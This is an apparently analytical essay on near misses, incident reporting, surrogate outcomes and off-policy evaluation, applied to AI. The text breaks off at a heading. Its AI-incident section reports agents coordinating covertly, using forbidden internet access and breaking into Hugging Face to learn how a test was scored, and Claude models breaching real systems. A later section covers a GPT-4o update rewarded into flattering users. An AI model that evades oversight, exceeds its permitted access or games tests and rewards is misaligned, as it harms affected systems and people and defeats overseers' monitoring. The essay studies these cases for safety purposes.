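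Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the first analysis found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979. They implied 2.3 accidents with severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one every four years in a country with a hundred reactors. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated from the plants' design that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The gap is large, even allowing for the fact that melting is a narrower category than severe damage. The precursor estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, at 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, which Sattison attributes partly to more reliable systems and added protection. He also warns that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has changed its methods too often for the reports to show an overall trend in risk.

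The method needs nearly complete reporting and a model of how accidents happen, and AI developers mostly lack both. The NRC gets nearly complete reports because the law requires them and government inspectors work permanently at every plant. Even nuclear analysts cannot always model an event. For 1990 they identified 28 precursors, but there were another 53 potentially significant events that they found impractical to analyse or knew too little about.

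### Whether small and large accidents share causes

Many safety programmes skip the modelling and try to reduce small incidents, expecting large ones to fall in proportion. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an insurance company engineer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he claimed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 similar ones causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Tamuz notes that engineers have long assumed only chance separates near accidents from accidents.

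Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, criticised the triangle in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Nobody has been able to find the records behind Heinrich's ratios, and serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. Manuele has pointed to American insurance data in which the frequency of small workers' compensation claims fell by about a third between 1999 and 2003, while that of the largest fell by only 7%. In 2005, a tower overfilled with fuel led to an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. Preventing people from tripping on stairs doesn't prevent this kind of accident, but an independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries' processes were safe.

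Near misses may still be informative about accidents of their own kind, because these criticisms apply to fixed ratios and to mixing different kinds of incident. In *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004), Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared near misses, damage and injuries on British railways and found largely similar causes at each level. At the clinics, an emergency message left unopened for six hours and one left unopened for two days probably have causes in common, while complaints about rude replies may be unrelated to both. The network should therefore ask how an incident could have led to serious harm before treating it as a warning.

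### Reading a near miss as a success

Even a relevant near miss can make people less careful. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made questionable decisions. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third ran into a problem but was saved by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one who failed. This is the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, and it appeared even though participants could see that luck had saved the mission.

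In another experiment, participants decided whether a Mars rover should drive on through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same information about the odds of damage and the earlier escapes added nothing to it. Dillon and Tinsley attribute the difference to people feeling less at risk after a near miss. Their later work with Matthew Cronin suggests that people take more precautions when a near miss is described as a disaster that almost happened than when it is described as one they escaped.

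The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known example of this pattern. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights. The crews returned safely each time, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

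Challenger launched on a morning close to freezing. Comparing the near misses with the uneventful flights would have given a more specific warning, that seal damage was more common in cold weather. The damaged flights alone showed no clear link with temperature, because the seals had suffered heat damage on warm days as well as cold ones. The commission's 1986 report covered all 24 flights. The seals were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

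### The AI incidents of 2026

Near misses preceded the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in back to mid-May, when AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal system. In late May an internal team saw some of this messaging, as well as forbidden internet access. Staff linked a security alert on 27 June to a cybersecurity test but, according to OpenAI, saw no need to stop the run. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing on 7 July.

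Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, as its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes. It announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and nearly eight weeks after its staff first noticed something odd. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

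The June decision resembles Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, in that people saw a problem but no serious damage, and carried on. But OpenAI's explanation for July sounds more like the Boeing 757 case. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how important the agents' messages were, even though another team had seen some of them in May.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records, but they could study the agents' reasoning in far more detail than anyone can recover from a plane crash. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board during the incident came from a set of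 198 that no model had ever solved, so other developers can look for agents stuck on tasks they cannot complete.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. However, it used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring, so this is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would detect something new.

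*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. In October it reported further unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. According to the Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

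These events show that capable agents will sometimes get past several safeguards to do better on a test, and that developers can take weeks to notice. They are much weaker evidence about agents that seek power or intend to hurt people. They also can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the OpenAI agents ran without many of the usual protections. OpenAI found that its production set-up could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Still, the limited damage is not very reassuring, since it depended partly on the goals the agents happened to have. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

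Unlike nuclear engineers, AI developers can put the same model back in the same situation thousands of times. METR wants investigations to establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Rerunning an incident could replace some of the guesswork in a precursor analysis with measured frequencies. However, reruns would not show how people and outside systems would have responded, and a model that recognises the rerun as a test may behave differently.

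### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

First accounts can be incomplete. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 28 July OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. By late August, OpenAI had described agents in an unrelated run in May that used exposed credentials to create a page on Hugging Face. Other incidents go unreported because reporting them is unpleasant. Tamuz gives the example of an FAA system for reporting near collisions, under which the agency could penalise pilots based on their own reports. The number of voluntary reports therefore depends on incentives as well as danger, and a rise can mean that people have become more honest.

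Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates how many incidents are missing from the records. Suppose one source lists 60 AI incidents, another lists 40, and 12 appear on both. The first source caught 12 of the second's 40, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 60 are 30% of the total, which must be 200. In general, with lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents and $m$ in common,

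$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200.$$

The two lists together contain $60 + 40 - 12 = 88$ different incidents, so an estimated 112 are missing from both. Chance alone makes the estimated total of 200 quite uncertain, and a standard formula gives it a 95% range of roughly 120 to 265.

The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the lists are independent. Suppose there were really 440 incidents, of which 40 made the news. Each list included half of those 40. Of the other 400, the first list included 10% and the second 5%.

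| | Total | First list | Second list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the news | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Obscure | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 440 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The lists look the same as before, so the estimate is still 200, less than half the true number. This could realistically happen with AI incidents, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both draw heavily on news reports. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose there were 200 incidents, but the second source left out half of the ones it would otherwise have included because it had seen them on the first list. It would then have 34 incidents, with 6 in common, and the estimate would rise to 340. A third list can reveal some kinds of dependence, but adding lists can't account for incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of them, such as those a company noticed and kept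 to itself.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, with different deadlines. The EU has separate reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring. The deadlines for the general-purpose models are in a voluntary code of practice.

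| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| AI Act, most capable models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) | August 2025 |
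| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | At most 15 days, sooner for the gravest cases | December 2027 or August 2028 |

A short deadline helps only if the company has noticed the event and has to report it. Most of SB 53's categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. It might fall under another category, for models that deceive their developers to evade controls, but that category excludes tests designed to elicit such deception and requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's code fits the break-in better because it requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. None of these rules would clearly have covered the messages that OpenAI's staff saw in May, when a report would have been most useful.

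Extending the duty to every near miss could backfire. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), warn that broad or vague duties discourage participation or flood the system with poor reports. They would make reporting compulsory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for the rest. This is sensible, but people who report voluntarily need protection like that given to pilots. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, and other developers may decide it is safer to say little. OpenAI arguably should answer for the damage, so regulators may have to protect reports of near misses but still penalise actual harm. The NASA system makes a similar distinction by excluding accidents from its protection.

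There are few results to judge these laws by so far. SB 53 requires California to publish anonymised summaries of the reports every year, starting in 2027. These summaries could show whether companies are reporting anything, but outsiders could not use them to estimate how many incidents are missing, because that would require matching the reports against other lists.

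## Do early signals predict late outcomes?

Incident reports describe harm that has happened or nearly happened. But many effects people hope for or fear from AI take months or years to appear, so anyone who has to decide sooner relies on a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of the late outcome. Doctors have used surrogates for decades, and some of these measurements have been badly misleading.

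After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. The researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to take that drug or a placebo.

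Investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the patients taking them were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The final report on the two drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), breaks down the deaths by cause.

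| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs more than doubled the deaths they were meant to prevent. Nonfatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a trial that relied on them as early signals would also have missed the danger.

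### Why a good sign can mislead

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. If $W$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the late outcome, this means that

$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S).$$

The criterion makes sense if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. If the heart drugs had worked only by suppressing extra beats, and those beats had been causing the sudden deaths, fewer patients on the drugs would have died.

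Statisticians call this result of the arrhythmia drugs the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper uses the same drugs as its example.

Meeting Prentice's criterion does not guarantee that changing the surrogate changes the outcome, because the criterion ignores factors that affect both, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele therefore suggested three questions to ask about any proposed surrogate, set out in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*. Suppose the clinics judge their message-screening AI by whether patients rate its replies as helpful.

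VanderWeele asks whether the treatment might do harm in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate. A friendly reply could wrongly tell a patient to stop taking a medicine, and the patient might be pleased with it but fall ill months later. He also asks whether something else might explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated. Healthy patients may simply give higher ratings than sick ones, in which case raising the ratings would not make anyone healthier.

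A surrogate can also mislead when the treatment improves it mainly in people whose outcomes don't depend on it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are healthy and 100 are frail. Compared with the old process, the AI satisfies 90 more of the healthy patients and 20 fewer of the frail ones, so the number of helpful ratings rises by 70. Whether the healthy patients are satisfied doesn't affect their health, but half of the 20 frail patients whom the AI has put off stop writing and end up in hospital, so ten more patients are in hospital even though the average rating has improved.

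If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", there is more reason to trust the surrogate, but this is still a judgment. A doctor could have answered "probably not" about the heart drugs before the trial.

### Predicting one late outcome from several early ones

A single early measurement is unlikely to capture everything a treatment does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into one prediction of the late outcome. It uses data from a short trial, which records the early measurements but ends before the late outcome, and older records on people outside the trial, which include both.

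Let $X$ be what was known about a person beforehand, such as their age, and let $S$ now stand for all the early measurements together. The surrogate index is the average late outcome, in the older records, of people with the same $S$ and $X$:

$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,].$$

The researcher calculates this prediction for everyone in the trial and compares the averages of the two groups. With random assignment, the estimated effect is

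$$\tau = E[\,\mu(S,X) \mid W=1\,] - E[\,\mu(S,X) \mid W=0\,].$$

This equals the true average effect on the late outcome under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means treatment in the trial is as good as random among people with the same $X$, which assigning treatment by coin toss ensures. Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion, applied to the early measurements as a group. Comparability means the early measurements predict the late outcome in the trial the same way they do in the older records.

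The old process led to only 10 cases of serious harm a year, too few for the clinics to build an index. They could instead build one for unplanned hospital admissions within a year of a message, which are far more common. Suppose the older records show that 4% of patients are admitted if they neither write again about the same problem within a week nor see a doctor within a month. Writing again adds 6 percentage points to that rate, and seeing a doctor subtracts 2. The network then runs a one-month trial.

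| | Old process | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote again within a week | 20% | 15% |
| Saw a doctor within a month | 30% | 20% |
| Predicted admissions within a year | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The prediction for the AI is $0.04 + 0.06 \times 0.15 - 0.02 \times 0.20 = 0.045$. The AI resolves more problems at the first attempt, which should reduce admissions by 3 per 1,000 patients, but it also leads fewer people to see a doctor, which should increase them by 2. Overall, the index predicts one fewer admission per 1,000 patients, and this prediction is available nearly a year before the admissions can be counted.

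Now suppose the AI also persuades 3 patients in every 1,000 to stop taking a medicine they need, and all of them end up in hospital. If neither early measurement reflects this, surrogacy fails. Admissions rise by 2 per 1,000, but the index still predicts a fall.

The older records can also mislead because sick people see doctors more often, so patients who saw a doctor may well have had more admissions than those who didn't. If seeing a doctor added 2 points in the records instead of subtracting 2, the index would predict five fewer admissions per 1,000, because it would count keeping patients away from doctors as a benefit. Adjusting for earlier illness corrects this only if the records describe the illness well enough.

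This kind of data cannot test whether surrogacy holds, because it includes nobody whose treatment and late outcome are both known. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on a job-training experiment in California whose participants had already been followed for nine years. They set aside the later results from one of its four sites, Riverside, and built their index from the other three, ignoring who had received the training at those three. Using only the first 18 months of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, they came close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment in Riverside.

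The standard error was also 35% smaller than with nine years of results, because the index leaves out variation in employment that the early data do not predict. However, the standard error does not account for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of indices that have worked in several studies of the same kind. A new job-training scheme could then use one of these indices. The clinics could not do this until somebody had followed patients of similar AI systems for long enough.

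### Policies chosen with an index

An index that is somewhat wrong about the size of an effect can still lead to the right choice if it ranks the options correctly. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, tested this at *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to decide which digital subscribers to offer a discount so that they wouldn't cancel. In August 2018 the newspaper cut the price for some subscribers, chosen partly at random, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks.

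The researchers analysed about 45,000 newspaper subscribers. They used six months of payments and reading habits to predict each subscriber's long-term revenue, then used the predictions to choose who should get a discount. Once the long-term revenue was known, they made a second policy from the real figures. The two policies did not perform statistically significantly differently. The policy based on predictions also did better than one based directly on short-term measures. Including a second experiment with about 95,000 subscribers, the researchers estimated that their approach would bring in $4–5 million more over three years than the newspaper's usual practice.

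*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of what online platforms have learned about such predictions, points out that the comparison between the two policies had little statistical power. It could easily have missed a moderate difference, although Yang and colleagues say they can rule out a large loss. The stakes were also low, since a newspaper that gives discounts to the wrong people loses some revenue and can choose differently next year.

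### Treatments that never stop

A training course or an eight-week discount ends, but a network that adopts an AI system usually means to keep using it. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that continued use causes a problem for the surrogate index even when its assumptions about the early period are correct. The index predicts what would happen if people had the treatment only until the early measurement and then went back to normal.

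Suppose the clinics' AI answers questions about blood pressure so readily that each month 1% of the patients who still measure their own stop for good. After a one-month trial, 1% have stopped. If almost nobody stopped or started under the old process, the index will predict a difference of 1% after a year as well. But more patients stop each month as they continue to use the AI, so the true difference after twelve months is $1 - 0.99^{12}$, or about 11%.

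Tran and colleagues propose using the trial itself to learn how people change from one period to the next, with and without the treatment, and projecting those changes forward. In this example, that would give the correct answer of 11%. Their method doesn't require older records, and the early measurements don't have to capture the treatment's whole effect. However, the measurements must describe people well enough to predict the next period, and the treatment's effect must follow the same pattern throughout. If the patients most inclined to stop all do so in the first month, the projection will be too high.

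### What online platforms have found

Technology companies have the most experience with this problem. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 trials a year, and a typical trial lasts three days to three months. Their paper is based on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign. A review of 200 trials at Netflix found that in 95% of them, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find a trial in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

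This is encouraging, but two months is not very long. A rate of agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how often companies launch the changes they test. If only 10 of 200 trials justified a launch, a company that never launched anything would also make the right decision 95% of the time. Companies usually end a trial early when the first results are very bad, so there is little evidence about whether those results would have reversed. The participants thought published examples exaggerate how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories, but they agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce.

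The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. Pandora, a music service, varied the number of adverts listeners heard and found some effects more than twice as large after a year as after two months. At Pinterest, a feature initially increased the number of daily users by 7% but later by only 2.5%, which may be too little to make the feature worthwhile.

Researchers also used Pandora's 21-month experiment to check estimates of long-term effects made from ordinary records. They tried a range of methods that did not use the random assignment, including some with detailed statistical controls. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. One likely reason is that people with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, so early activity predicts later activity without causing it.

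The participants therefore preferred to learn how early effects relate to late ones from long past trials. Few companies have enough of these, since they need at least as many long trials as there are early measurements in their index. Comparing early and late effects across trials can also mislead. If one group in a trial happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both effects will look larger, and the two will appear to be connected even if the change did nothing. Researchers can demonstrate this by shuffling the records of who received which version. They can avoid it by measuring the early effect in one random half of the users and the late effect in the other, much as Netflix did when it scored its launch rules.

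Many participants favoured the simpler approach of using an early version of the outcome itself. The clinics, for example, would use admissions in the first month to predict admissions in the first year. This approach is often hard to improve on, and managers can understand it, whereas they lose trust in a complicated index if nobody can explain why it moved. Simple measures do worse when the outcome is an infrequent event, such as booking a trip, or when the product is new. Both problems apply to a clinic network that wants to know about serious harm from its first AI system.

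### Changes that tend to reverse

Reversals do happen, and Sigerson and colleagues describe several.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent users only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook turned off some of the ranking terms that push down clickbait and similar content | After a month, users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items | Users were less active after two years |
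| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |

All three changes affected the quality of what people saw. An experiment at Bing suggests why quality is so often involved. When the company deliberately made its search results worse, people at first refined their searches more to complete the same task, but over time they lost confidence and came back less often. A company that judged search results by the number of searches would have mistaken the early increase for success.

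The participants also mentioned some pricing trials, and games that charge players so aggressively that revenue rises until the players leave. In the examples about quality and games, the change improves the early measurement by using up something that takes a long time to rebuild, such as people's trust. The effect of such a change is more likely to reverse. A change that builds trust can look bad at first because trust takes a long time to build.

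Early measurements can also stop predicting later outcomes when people try to improve the measurements themselves. One participant described a company that finds that users who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60. The company could start sending everyone a notification every 7 days. More users would then be active on day 7, but this might no longer predict whether they are active on day 60. The same can happen when a developer trains an AI system to do well on an early measurement.

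### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Among other changes, it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before its release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model because the other results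 were good.

People probably did like the new version in the trial. A thumbs-up is a reasonable sign of a good reply when training aims to make the model useful, because people tend to like useful replies. It becomes a worse sign once training rewards the model for getting a thumbs-up, since flattery can also earn one. The trial could not reveal this problem because it measured much the same thing as the reward.

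OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if trials with users looked good. It also planned to add a stage in which volunteers could try a model and comment on it before launch. These changes give more weight to testers' impressions, which were the best early signal in this case. People can easily explain away impressions that conflict with a favourable number, so it helps to decide in advance that impressions can stop a release.

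The episode provides little evidence about the long-term effects of flattery, because OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could find out whether people who relied on it for months would make worse decisions.

### Early signals that exaggerate a danger

Early signals can also make a danger look greater than it is. In an invented example, researchers test whether a chatbot could change people's political views. Support for a new tax is 15 percentage points higher after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argues for it.

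A chatbot that covertly argued for the tax over several months could have an effect much smaller than 15 points, despite the longer exposure, if most users rarely mentioned taxes. The test conversation is open and concentrates on the tax, while the covert arguments would depend on users raising the subject.

A small effect could still matter in a close election if a popular chatbot argued for the same side with everyone. To find out how large the effect was, the researchers would have to measure people's views after months of ordinary use. Repeating the short test with more people would only measure the short-term effect more precisely.

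### When the model changes before the results arrive

Even a good long-term study may describe a system that is no longer in use. Suppose the clinics replace their AI every three months. By the time the last health effects of the January-to-March version have appeared, the clinics will be about to adopt their sixth version. A patient who joins a trial in January will also have received replies from four versions by the end of December, so the patient's health at that point reflects the combined effect of all four.

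Sigerson and colleagues describe long trials in which one group keeps receiving updates while the other stays with the original product. For the clinics, such a trial would compare using a regularly updated AI with keeping the old process. It would still help the network decide whether to have an AI at all, but would not establish that the latest version was safe.

Some of what the network learns depends little on the version. Doctors will probably open forwarded messages about as quickly as before, and patients unhappy with a reply will probably be about as likely to phone. The connection between early measurements and admissions may also hold for the new version, provided it helps and harms patients in the same ways as the old one. The workshop participants warned that an index built on one kind of change can be very misleading for another, and that even an index for the same kind of change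 can go out of date.

Late results can also correct the method of prediction. In the earlier example, the index predicted one fewer admission per 1,000 patients, but there were two more. By the time the network discovers this, it will have long since stopped using that version. But it will know that its early measurements miss something important, and it can look for the cause before trusting the same index about the current version.

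The size of the effect is the part that goes out of date fastest. Suppose a trial finds that one version of an AI tutor raised pupils' test scores by 5 points, with a standard error of 1 point, and that the effects of successive versions typically differ with a standard deviation of 3 points. The uncertainty about the next version is then

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}.$$

A trial four times as large would halve the standard error but reduce the total uncertainty only to about 3.0 points. Once a trial is reasonably precise, a school would learn more about the next version by running a small trial of that version, or by finding out how much versions usually differ.

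English schools have this problem now. The Department for Education's *Evidence-informed policymaking and fast-changing technology* (2026) sets out eight principles for cases where a technology changes faster than research can give definitive answers. Donald (2026), who chairs the department's Science Advisory Council, summarises them in *AI and Inequalities in Schools*. Policymakers should combine different sources of evidence, assess the limits of each and update their conclusions as new findings come in, which the council calls "Bayesian Evidence Accumulation". They should also ask whether a product helps children to learn in the long term, and not only to answer the question in front of them.

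This advice is better than waiting for a definitive trial of a product that will soon be replaced, or ignoring every study of an earlier version. But anyone who follows it has to decide how much an old result should count for a new product, which depends on how similar the two are. In the tutor example, someone who treated the old trial as a trial of the new version would put the uncertainty at 1 point when it was actually 3.2.

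Leaton Gray (2026), in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, doubts that product trials can answer the most important questions. The British government is spending £24 million on a programme to test educational technology in more than 1,000 schools and colleges, and it envisages AI tutoring for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. Leaton Gray worries about how children develop when they no longer need to do a task themselves.

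She does not present measurements showing that AI harms development, but her concern is a reason to doubt test scores as a surrogate. In older records, pupils with high scores may do well later partly because they had to learn the material to get those scores. If an AI helps pupils get the same scores with less learning, that connection no longer holds, and an index based on it will be too optimistic. Researchers could check this by testing pupils several months later without the AI. The results would stay useful for longer than an estimate of one product's effect, because many later products will also do part of pupils' work for them.

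## Can unrecorded outcomes be estimated?

Many outcomes that matter to the clinics are never recorded, including what would have happened to patients under a policy that nobody tried. Sometimes the records made under an old policy contain enough information to estimate how a new one would have done. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation.

### Reweighting old records

Suppose the clinics' AI classed 10,000 of last year's messages as borderline. It forwarded a random 10% of them to doctors and answered the rest itself. Of the 1,000 patients whose messages it forwarded, 20 came to harm within a month. This count is so high because it includes much milder problems than the serious harms. The network wants to know what the rate of harm would have been if the AI had forwarded all 10,000.

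For message $i$, let $x_i$ be what the AI knew about it, $a_i$ what the AI did with it, and $r_i$ the result, which is 1 if the patient came to harm and 0 otherwise. Let $\mu(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the old policy takes action $a$ on a message like $x$, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ the same probability under the new policy. The inverse propensity estimator, which *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, is

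$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

Each outcome's weight is the new policy's probability of taking the action that led to it, divided by the old policy's probability of taking that action. The new policy forwards every message, so a forwarded message has a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$ and an answered one has a weight of zero. The estimate is $10 \times 20 / 10{,}000$, or 2%.

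The network could have got the same answer here by dividing 20 by 1,000. The weights become useful when the old policy forwarded messages from some patients more often than from others. Suppose it forwarded 18% of borderline messages from people aged 65 or over, but 2% of those from younger people.

| Age | Messages | Forwarded | Harms among forwarded | Weight | Estimated harms if the AI forwards all |
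|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 5,000 | 900 | 19 | 5.6 | 106 |
| Under 65 | 5,000 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | | 156 |

The estimate falls to about 1.6%, because the forwarded messages came mostly from older patients, who were more likely to come to harm. But nearly a third of it now depends on one younger patient. The estimate would have been 1.1% if that patient had stayed well, and 2.1% if one more younger patient had come to harm. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) warns that inverse propensity estimates often vary a lot by chance, especially when the new policy differs greatly from the old one.

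Rare outcomes make this much worse. Suppose the network uses the original 1,000 randomly forwarded messages to estimate the rate of serious harm, and the true rate is 1 in 100,000. About 99% of the time, the sample will contain no cases of serious harm and the estimate will be zero. The rest of the time, it will almost always contain one, and the estimate will be 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. The method is right on average, but every estimate it can give in this case is far from the true rate.

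### Adding a prediction

Another approach is to train a model that predicts the result of each action, and to average its predictions over all the messages. This avoids large weights, but the answer is only as good as the model. The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. If $\hat r(x,a)$ is the model's prediction, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{DR}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

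The first term is the prediction, and the second corrects it using the recorded outcomes. Suppose the model predicts a 1.5% chance of harm for every borderline message that the AI forwards. Among the 1,000 forwarded at random, it predicts 15 harms, but 20 occurred. Each of the 5 extra harms has a weight of 10, so the correction adds 50 harms per 10,000 messages, or 0.5 percentage points. The estimate is again 2%.

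The estimator also works if the predictions are right and the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the model correctly predicts 2%, but the network mistakenly puts the share of messages the AI forwarded at 20%. Weighting alone would give 1%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 2%, because the model's errors cancel out and so the correction is zero.

If both parts are wrong, the estimate is usually wrong too. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) analyses how the errors combine. With a prediction of 1.5% and the mistaken belief about the 20%, the estimate would be 1.75%, which is closer to the true value than either method alone would give.

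Good predictions can also reduce the effect of chance, but they help little with rare harms. Even an excellent model will predict only a small chance of serious harm for most of the patients who later suffer it. For these patients, the difference between the outcome and the prediction is almost 1, and the formula still multiplies it by the weight. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) notes that the variance of a doubly robust estimate depends largely on how similar the two policies are.

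### When the records omit the reason for a decision

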